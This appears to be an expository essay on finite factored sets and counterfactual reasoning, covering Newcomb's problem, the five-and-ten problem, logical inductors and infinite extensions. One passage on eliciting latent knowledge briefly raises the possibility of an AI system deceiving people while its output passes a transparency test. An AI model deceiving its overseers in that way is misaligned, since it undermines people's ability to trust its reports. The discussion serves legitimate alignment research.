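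A causal decision theorist will object that the table leaves out the worlds where Ruth defects and Sam cooperates. The theorist can add them by giving Ruth's act its own rule, which may ignore both bits. The rule "always cooperate" is worth 0.8. The rule "always defect" is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is one point more, as the dominance argument requires. As with the perfect predictor, the causal verdict depends on worlds in which the agent acts against the reasoning she shares with someone else.

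### When the history is almost the whole past

Ruth's act has only two factors in its history, but real events have far more. One reader of Garrabrant's proposal asked what it would mean for Vermont to have had a snowstorm last night. The region's weather on the previous day did not lead to a storm, so it is confusing to hold that weather fixed and add the storm. Changing the previous day's weather too moves the difficulty back by a day. Light can travel halfway round the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, so almost everything that happened on Earth before last night could have influenced the weather. The reader suspected that an event would have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some time to be counterfactable.

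Another reader answered that the real world is highly modular, so that much less is entangled than the objection assumes. Garrabrant instead accepted that the histories are large, and said that updateless agents already face calculations too big to carry out. He suggested three ways for more realistic agents to cope.

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma might first condition on what has already happened, taking as given everything up to the moment they entered separate cells. This leaves much less in the history of each choice. It works well for many ordinary decisions, but it changes what Ruth's options are worth. Suppose the shared bit was settled before she and Sam were separated, and it came out as 0. Sam then defects whatever Ruth does, so cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 1. Ruth can no longer set the shared bit, which is what made cooperating worth 2. To keep that possibility,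 she would have to treat the result of the shared reasoning as open even though everything that led to it is in the past.

Agents can also reason with a coarser model of the world. In a model of Vermont where "storm or no storm" is a factor, changing the storm automatically has a definite result. For example, adding a storm would not close the schools the evening before, because the storm is orthogonal to the earlier forecast. A finer model could include the previous day's air pressure as a factor in the history of both the storm and the forecast, and then the schools might close. The coarse model gives a definite answer because whoever built it had already decided what the storm would leave unchanged.

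Finally, Garrabrant suggests treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. One can keep adding details to an event until it nearly screens off its history from what matters, though he doesn't define how to measure closeness. In Ruth's dilemma one detail is enough, since both "she cooperates because Z is 1" and "she cooperates because N is 1" can be made exact. The hard part is deciding which detail to add.

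Garrabrant also applied this idea to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. He proposed that the system add notes to its output until the output and notes together screen off the computation behind them from everything people care about. A reader objected that a complete record of the computation would pass this test without telling people whether the system was deceiving them. Garrabrant replied that people's understanding of the output has to do the screening off.

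### Whether the factors already contain the counterfactuals

A more general objection is that the theory assumes what it is meant to explain. Anyone who writes the possible worlds as a product claims that each factor could have had a different answer while the others stayed the same, which is already a claim about what could have been otherwise. This objection resembles the charge of circularity that Menzies and Price faced over the phrase "bring about".

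The assumption is easy to see in how Garrabrant and colleagues turn a causal graph into a factored set. On a day with rain and no sprinkler, the wet lawn's factor for "sprinkler but no rain" still specifies whether the lawn would have been wet in that case, though nothing that happened that day reveals the answer. The 2022 causal recipe is similar, since its factors are rules for what somebody would do in every situation, including those that never arise.

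Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argues that this kind of circle is unavoidable because people can understand counterfactuals only from within the practice of using them. He rejects as absurd David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as this one, and concludes that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. If they are an inevitable part of how people interpret the world, they can only be described from the inside. If they are an optional tool, people justify using it by imagining how they would fare with different tools in different circumstances, which is also counterfactual reasoning.

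Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on this idea. The winner, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, accepts that people made up counterfactuals but denies that they made up causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes influence which of them survive. In a world with causes, selecting agents for their ability to bring about certain results favours those that reason causally. Leong agrees that counterfactual thinking is an evolutionary adaptation, but he thinks it would be hard to describe evolution without talking about what would have happened. That seems right about explanations of why a trait spread. But selection itself involves only organisms that actually lived and died, so it can shape the counterfactuals an agent uses without itself depending on counterfactuals.

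*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* compares two circuits to separate what people contribute from what the world does. Both have the same 1 kΩ resistor, but one has a supply that keeps the voltage at 1 V, and the other has a source that keeps the current at 1 mA. The circuits are in the same state, yet engineers say that the voltage causes the current in the first and that the current causes the voltage in the second. Changing the resistor would change the current in the first circuit and the voltage in the second.

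| Resistor | With the voltage supply | With the current source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kΩ | 1 V, 1 mA | 1 V, 1 mA |
| 2 kΩ | 1 V, 0.5 mA | 2 V, 1 mA |

In the language of factored sets, resistance and voltage are the factors in the first circuit, and resistance and current in the second. Which description is correct depends on the power supply, which is a physical part of the circuit, and not on the state of the resistor.

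A commenter objected that this explains counterfactuals with more counterfactuals, because it depends on what would happen if someone did change the resistor. The poster largely accepted this. He replied that counterfactuals belong to people's maps of the world but aren't arbitrary, because a map has to match the world to be useful. Another commenter recommended giving up counterfactuals and asking only what will happen in a similar setup next time. An engineer can do that by rebuilding the circuit with a different resistor and measuring it.

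The charge of circularity therefore seems partly right. Factors can't reduce counterfactuals to something else, but evidence can still count for or against a factorization. Garrabrant and colleagues make this evidence easier to gather by proving that two questions are orthogonal if they stay independent throughout any one small range of probabilities for the factors. Data from several populations with slightly different frequencies can therefore support a claim of orthogonality, though no finite number of populations can prove it.

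But such data concern what is independent across many cases, and a counterfactual is about one case. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) make the missing assumption explicit. They represent a counterfactual by a pair of worlds, actual and alternative, with a single probability distribution over both. The distribution determines how much the two worlds share, from nothing to everything. They point out that standard theories, such as Pearl's and Lewis's, instead make the two worlds as similar as possible by definition.

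Suppose someone bets on tails and a fair coin lands heads. If her bet and the coin are factors, replacing the bet leaves the coin as it was, so she would have won by betting on heads. The framework of Park and colleagues allows this description, but it also allows the coin in the alternative world to be a fresh toss, which gives her only a 50% chance of winning. Nobody sees both worlds, so no record of bets and tosses can show which description is right. The chimera function rules out the fresh toss in advance by keeping every other factor as it was.

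Hardly anyone would choose the second description for a coin that has already landed. Newcomb's problem is harder because people disagree about what should stay the same. Any two of the choice, the contents of the box and the correctness of the prediction determine the third, just as any two of voltage, current and resistance do in a circuit. An engineer can find out which two are the factors in the circuit by examining the supply. In Newcomb's problem, one would have to examine how the predictor works, which the story does not describe. If it runs the agent's algorithm, the relevant experiment would be to give that same algorithm a different output, and nobody can do that the way an engineer changes a resistor.

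## Logical counterfactuals and where the factors come from, 2021 to 2026

An engineer can find a circuit's factors by examining its power supply, but there is nothing similar to examine when an agent's choice is the output of a fixed program. The program returns the same output every time it runs. To treat the choice as a factor, someone has to list worlds in which the program returns something else and decide what else is true in them.

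### The worlds that a proof removes

In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 because it proves the sentence P: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". P is true and the proof is valid, but the agent mistakenly treats P as information about what it would have got by taking the $10. A factored set with two factors shows the difference between P and that information, although Demski and Garrabrant do not use one. The factors are which bill the agent takes and whether the $10 bill is genuine or worthless.

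| The agent takes | The $10 bill is | The agent gets | Is P true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | genuine | $5 | yes |
| $5 | worthless | $5 | yes |
| $10 | genuine | $10 | no |
| $10 | worthless | $0 | yes |

P is true in both worlds where the agent takes the $5, even the one where the $10 bill is genuine. The history of P contains both factors, so P comes strictly after the choice. The agent needed to know whether the bill is genuine, which is orthogonal to the choice. Instead it relies on P, which depends on its own decision, and taking the $5 then makes P true.

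Factored sets can therefore explain why proofs of such sentences are a bad guide to action, but the explanation uses the two lower rows of the table. The agent takes the $5 and can prove that it does, and this proof rules out both rows. In the remaining worlds, the choice has only one possible answer, so the agent has nothing to compare it with. An onlooker who hasn't worked out what the program does can keep the lower rows, but an agent that knows every consequence of its own source code can keep them only by reasoning about worlds it knows to be contradictory.

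The theory also doesn't constrain what someone writes in those rows. Suppose a list has two worlds, one where the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and one where it takes the $10 and gets $10. The choice is the only factor, so "the agent takes the $10" is counterfactable and leads to $10. If the second world is changed so that the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing, the choice is still the only factor, and taking the $10 still has a definite result, now $0. People prefer the first list because they have seen others spend $10 bills, but they have no such experience of a program returning an output that it doesn't return.

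With arithmetic, even the extent of the changes is hard to specify. Suppose an agent takes only the closed box if a certain remote digit of π is even, and both boxes if it is odd. The digit is odd. In a world where the agent takes only the closed box, either the digit or the agent's program is different. If the digit is different, so are the sum of the digits up to that point and the output of every other program that uses the digit. Someone who makes the digit a factor has to put it in the history of that sum and those outputs. The changed digit also contradicts the formulas for calculating π, so she has to decide which of them to give up. The pairs of worlds in *Counterfactual spaces* don't avoid this difficulty, because someone has to describe the alternative world before assigning it a probability.

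### Worlds from uncertainty about mathematics

Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can treat both answers as open. A logical inductor, the market-like algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, does the same in a systematic way. Garrabrant recalls that inferring logical causality from these probabilities was among the first uses that he and his colleagues considered for the algorithm. The plan would work roughly as follows:

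1. Choose some mathematical statements, such as claims about what particular programs return, and treat each as a question with two answers.
2. At some stage of the inductor, read off the probability of every combination of answers. The combinations that it has not yet ruled out are the possible worlds.
3. Find out which questions are independent, including questions built from others, such as whether two programs return the same thing.
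4. Treat these independences as orthogonality, and work out from them which questions come before which.

If this worked, nobody would have to stipulate that an agent's output comes before a prediction of it. The argument that used certain frequencies in Newcomb's problem to place the choice before the contents of the box could use the inductor's probabilities instead.

It would also help with a limitation that Garrabrant discussed with Filan. Filan asked how one could learn the factors of something like his own life, which can't be rerun many times. Garrabrant answered that inferring time makes most sense for a trial one can repeat a very large number of times. A fixed computation is an extreme case because every rerun gives the same result, but an inductor can still assign probabilities to that result.

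The original idea was to apply Pearl's method for inferring causal graphs. Garrabrant came to think that this "was doomed to fail" because mathematical statements so often determine one another. For example, whether each of two numbers is even determines whether their sum is even. *Factored space models*, a 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, illustrates the same problem for graphs with the temperature of a gas, which reflects the average energy of its particles. A factored set can include both an average and its parts, since all of them are partitions of the same set of worlds. Garrabrant therefore considered factored sets much closer to what the plan requires, though still far from ready.

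### Two unknown digits

The main obstacle appears with only four worlds. An inductor that cannot yet compute two remote digits of π has no reason to favour odd or even for either digit, or to connect the two, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. Let X be the question of whether the first digit is even, Y whether the second is even, and Z whether the two have the same parity.

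Any two of these questions are independent. For example, the probability that the first digit is even and the two match is 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. But the answers to any two of them determine the third. If we treat these independences as orthogonality, we get a contradiction:

1. X is independent of Y and of Z, so its history shares no factor with either of theirs.
2. The history of "What are the answers to Y and Z?" contains only factors from those two histories, so X shares no factor with this combined question.
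3. The answers to Y and Z determine the answer to X, so every factor in the history of X is also in the history of the combined question.
4. The history of X is therefore empty, which means that X has only one possible answer. But it has two.

Orthogonality and probability differ at the second step. A question that shares no factor with Y and none with Z also shares none with the pair, but a question can be statistically independent of Y and Z separately and still depend on the pair.

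Garrabrant expects an inductor to produce this pattern often, at least approximately. A short calculation shows how special it is. Let *x* be the probability that the first digit is even and *y* the probability that the second is, and suppose that the digits are independent. Then

P(X and Z both "yes") − P(X "yes") · P(Z "yes") = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1).

X and Z are independent only if this is zero, so either the first digit is already certain or *y* is exactly one half. The difference is 0.096 when *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.7, which is easy to notice, but only 0.005 when *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.51. An inductor's early probabilities could easily be wrong by more than that, so nearly equal worlds cause almost as much trouble as equal ones.

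Ruling out such coincidences is reasonable for metal coins, since probably none is perfectly fair. But someone who knows nothing about a digit will normally give each answer the same probability. Garrabrant told Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's really allows for rational probabilities, meaning fractions such as 1/2 and 1/4. Filan thought the problem might be even worse, because every probability that a computer calculates belongs to a vanishingly small part of the real numbers. That worry seems to go too far, since 0.6 and 0.7 are fractions too and cause no trouble here. The trouble comes from special values, and the most common one when an agent is ignorant is one half.

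### Adding symmetries

Garrabrant sketched a repair for Filan, adding a set of symmetries to the factored set. His example is strings of five bits, with one factor per position. If any two positions may trade places without changing the probabilities, the bits are still independent, but they must also all have the same probability of being 1. If 0 and 1 may trade places as well, that probability is one half, and all 32 strings are equally likely. The equal probabilities then follow from the structure of the model and are no longer a coincidence.

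Garrabrant warned that his main theorem, which connects orthogonality with independence, would not carry over in any simple way. The example of the two digits shows why. Suppose X and Y are the factors, and "even" and "odd" can be swapped in each. The only probability distribution that respects these symmetries makes the four worlds equally likely. X and Z are therefore independent in every allowed distribution, even though X is in the history of Z.

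The symmetries also leave the order undecided. They make the four worlds equally likely whether the factors are X and Y, X and Z, or Y and Z. Each pair puts a different question last, as the three factorizations of Newcomb's problem did. Other statements might help to choose among the pairs. If many calculations use only one of the digits, and few depend only on whether the two match, it is natural to treat the digits as the factors. But the inductor would then need a rule for preferring simpler models, which the symmetries don't provide.

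Garrabrant thought he was more likely to work on this extension than on the others he listed for Filan, because he expected it to matter for embedded agents.

### Independence whatever the numbers

Garrabrant calls the theorem at risk here the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. The theorem is that two questions are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The same holds for orthogonality and independence given the answer to a third question.

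The easy half of the theorem is that if two questions depend on separate factors, and the factors are independent, then the questions are independent too. The other half is that whenever two questions share a factor, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent. The dependence between two answers is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors, such as *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1) in the example of the digits. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a thin set of values, so probabilities picked at random will almost always make two questions that share a factor dependent.

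*The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces*, a post from November 2023, uses this result to justify the definition of orthogonality. If two things are independent because of how the world is structured, they should be independent whatever the probabilities are, and orthogonality should cover every case of such independence.

The version in *Factored space models* (2024), by Garrabrant and colleagues, extends a standard result about causal graphs to variables that determine one another. The standard result shows that *d-separation*, a rule for reading from a graph's arrows which variables must be independent, finds every such independence.

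The paper's proof that structural time matches ancestry in causal graphs is of limited use for logical counterfactuals, because it starts from a graph, and nobody has a graph of which mathematical facts cause which. An agent can use the paper's theorems to work out which questions are independent, but the theorems give it no reason to treat whatever is structurally later as under its control.

### Hidden factors and the search for an order

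Inferring an order from data requires guessing at factors that nobody has seen. The part of the theory about inferring time, which Garrabrant published while at MIRI, starts with a list of worlds that an observer can tell apart. One then looks for a larger factored set of hidden worlds, rather than factoring the list itself, and for a function that maps each hidden world to an observable one. Two hidden worlds may therefore look the same to the observer. The two-boxer's account of Newcomb's problem has three hidden factors (a disposition and two rates of following through), and so eight hidden worlds but only four observable ones.

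Data can count against a model of this kind even when no two questions are independent. Garrabrant suggests comparing how many numbers each description needs. A model with *n* two-answer factors needs *n* probabilities, whereas an arbitrary distribution over *k* worlds needs *k* − 1. A model with few factors and many observable worlds therefore fits only some distributions. In Newcomb's problem, a model whose factors are the choice and the correctness of the prediction has two adjustable probabilities, but an arbitrary distribution over the four possible outcomes needs three, so most tables of frequencies would refute the model. The two-boxer's model has three adjustable probabilities and can match any table. A table that fits the smaller model would normally be evidence for it, but the table in Newcomb's problem is made up as part of the story, so its fit is not evidence.

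The observer may also see only some of the worlds, as when a survey reaches only people who agreed to play. Garrabrant proposes a weaker kind of inference for such cases. It uses a function that gives some hidden worlds no observable counterpart.

Because a model can have any number of hidden factors, it was unclear in 2021 whether a program could always determine what follows from a given set of independences. A program could check all models up to a certain size, and a single model in which X is not before Y would refute the claim that X must come before Y. But if the claim held in every model checked, a larger one might still refute it. For any finite list of worlds, histories can overlap in only finitely many ways, so some size is always large enough, but nobody knew how to calculate that size.

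Matthias Mayer, who later helped write *Factored space models*, reports in his bachelor's thesis, *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, that the problem is decidable, meaning that a program exists that always stops with the right answer. The thesis replaces partitions and factorizations with functions and products, which are more familiar to statisticians. Decidability doesn't guarantee an efficient method, and Mayer said in later comments that he would probably look for one next. The number of partitions grows quickly, from 15 for four worlds to 4,140 for eight. Ten true-or-false statements give 1,024 worlds, and Garrabrant described the number of partitions of those to Filan as "obnoxiously huge".

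Mayer has also translated Garrabrant's best-known inference back into Pearl's setting. If two variables together determine a third, and the third is independent of the first in a way that isn't a numerical coincidence, then the first is an ancestor of the second in every causal model that fits. Users of causal graphs can therefore also reach Garrabrant's conclusion about Newcomb's problem if they count whether the prediction is right as a variable and accept that its independence from the choice is structural.

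The visible parts of a computation needn't be its factors either. Garrabrant suggested to Filan that people may find neural networks confusing because they treat artificial neurons as separate things, when they may be mixtures of something more basic, as grueness is a mixture of colour and number. He was answering Filan's remark that finding good concepts is related to, but different from, finding the concepts a system uses. This distinction also matters for decisions, because a set of factors that describes an agent's program well might not include anything the agent could recognise as its choice.

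### Infinitely many factors

An inductor eventually assigns probabilities to infinitely many statements, so a theory restricted to finite sets can cover only some of them. Garrabrant also wanted infinite sets because physical time appears to be continuous. Pearl's graphs require direct causes, but in continuous time there is a third moment between any two. Structural time is more like ancestry than parenthood, so it doesn't require a next moment.

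The fundamental theorem can fail when there are infinitely many factors. Garrabrant gave Filan the example of an infinite string of independent bits and two questions about it, whether the bits are all zeros and whether they are all ones. If "all zeros" has positive probability, bits far along the string must be almost certain to be 0, so "all ones" has probability zero. At least one of the two events therefore always has probability zero, and such an event is independent of every other event. So the two questions are independent in every allowed distribution even though both depend on every bit, which contradicts the theorem.

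Histories can also fail to exist. One can tell whether an infinite string of bits contains only finitely many ones without looking at the first ten bits, or the first million. Any bit can be left out, but the answer can't be determined if all of them are, so there is no smallest sufficient set. Declaring the history empty would make the question orthogonal to itself, as if its answer were fixed. This fits Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which implies that the answer is "yes" with probability 0 or 1 whenever the bits are independent. Garrabrant still disliked the definition. In his 2021 paper he was more hopeful about merging factors until only finitely many remain, and calling two questions orthogonal if they are orthogonal after some such merger.

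Later work recovered much of the finite theory for infinite spaces. *Countably Factored Spaces* considers only compact metrizable spaces, which can be approximated by finite ones, and suitably well-behaved partitions of them. The important definitions then carry over unchanged, but the paper gives up on proving one direction of the fundamental theorem. *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* gives a proof for pairs of events in the general setting of modern probability theory, where arguments that rely on finite sets are unavailable.

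At one point, Mayer reported that his own extension was nearly finished except for conditional orthogonality on uncountable sets. In July 2025 he posted *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which constructs histories for infinite products of probabilities and has its own version of the fundamental theorem. It treats a history as a random set of factors, because which factors matter can depend on what happens. The woman with the umbrella is a finite example. If it rains, whether she carries the umbrella depends on her plan for rain, and otherwise it depends on her plan for sunshine.

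Mayer wants the infinite theory because the world is probably infinite in some respects. He hopes for a result like the law of large numbers, which would guarantee that someone with enough data gets close to the right structure. For a single fixed computation, there is no more data of that kind to collect. An inductor can only run for longer, and as it does, it rules out the worlds in which the computation returns anything other than its actual output.

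### What an inductor could tell an agent about the $10

This later mathematics, in Mayer's papers and *Factored space models*, is about probability and causal inference. It doesn't apply factored sets to decision problems such as the five-and-ten problem, or carry out Garrabrant's plan for logical causality.

The table of genuine and worthless bills gives some idea of what would happen if the plan did work. Let *q* be the probability that the $10 bill is genuine, given that the agent takes it. Taking it is worth $10*q* on average, so the agent should take it if *q* is above one half. A logical inductor calculates *q* by dividing the probability of "takes the $10 and gets $10" by the probability of "takes the $10". If the agent is almost certain to take the $5, both probabilities are close to zero, and their ratio can be almost anything. Traders in the market earn next to nothing by correcting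 the ratio, because bets that depend on the agent taking the $10 are nearly always called off. If *q* happens to be 0.3, the agent takes the $5, and nothing it experiences afterward corrects the mistake.

A factorization would help here. If the agent knew that the quality of the bill is orthogonal to its choice, it could examine the bill, take the $5 for the sake of argument, and apply what it learned to the case where it takes the $10. It would no longer need to have taken the $10 before to find out what the bill is worth.

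But the agent has to learn of this orthogonality from probabilities too. It can do so only while both choices still have a reasonable probability, so it must learn this early, before the inductor can predict what the agent will do. It would then have to keep that early structure while using later, better estimates of everything else. Demski's policy selection similarly divides the work between an early and a late stage. It leaves open how early the first stage should be, and a very early inductor might not yet assign a high probability to 10 being more than 5.
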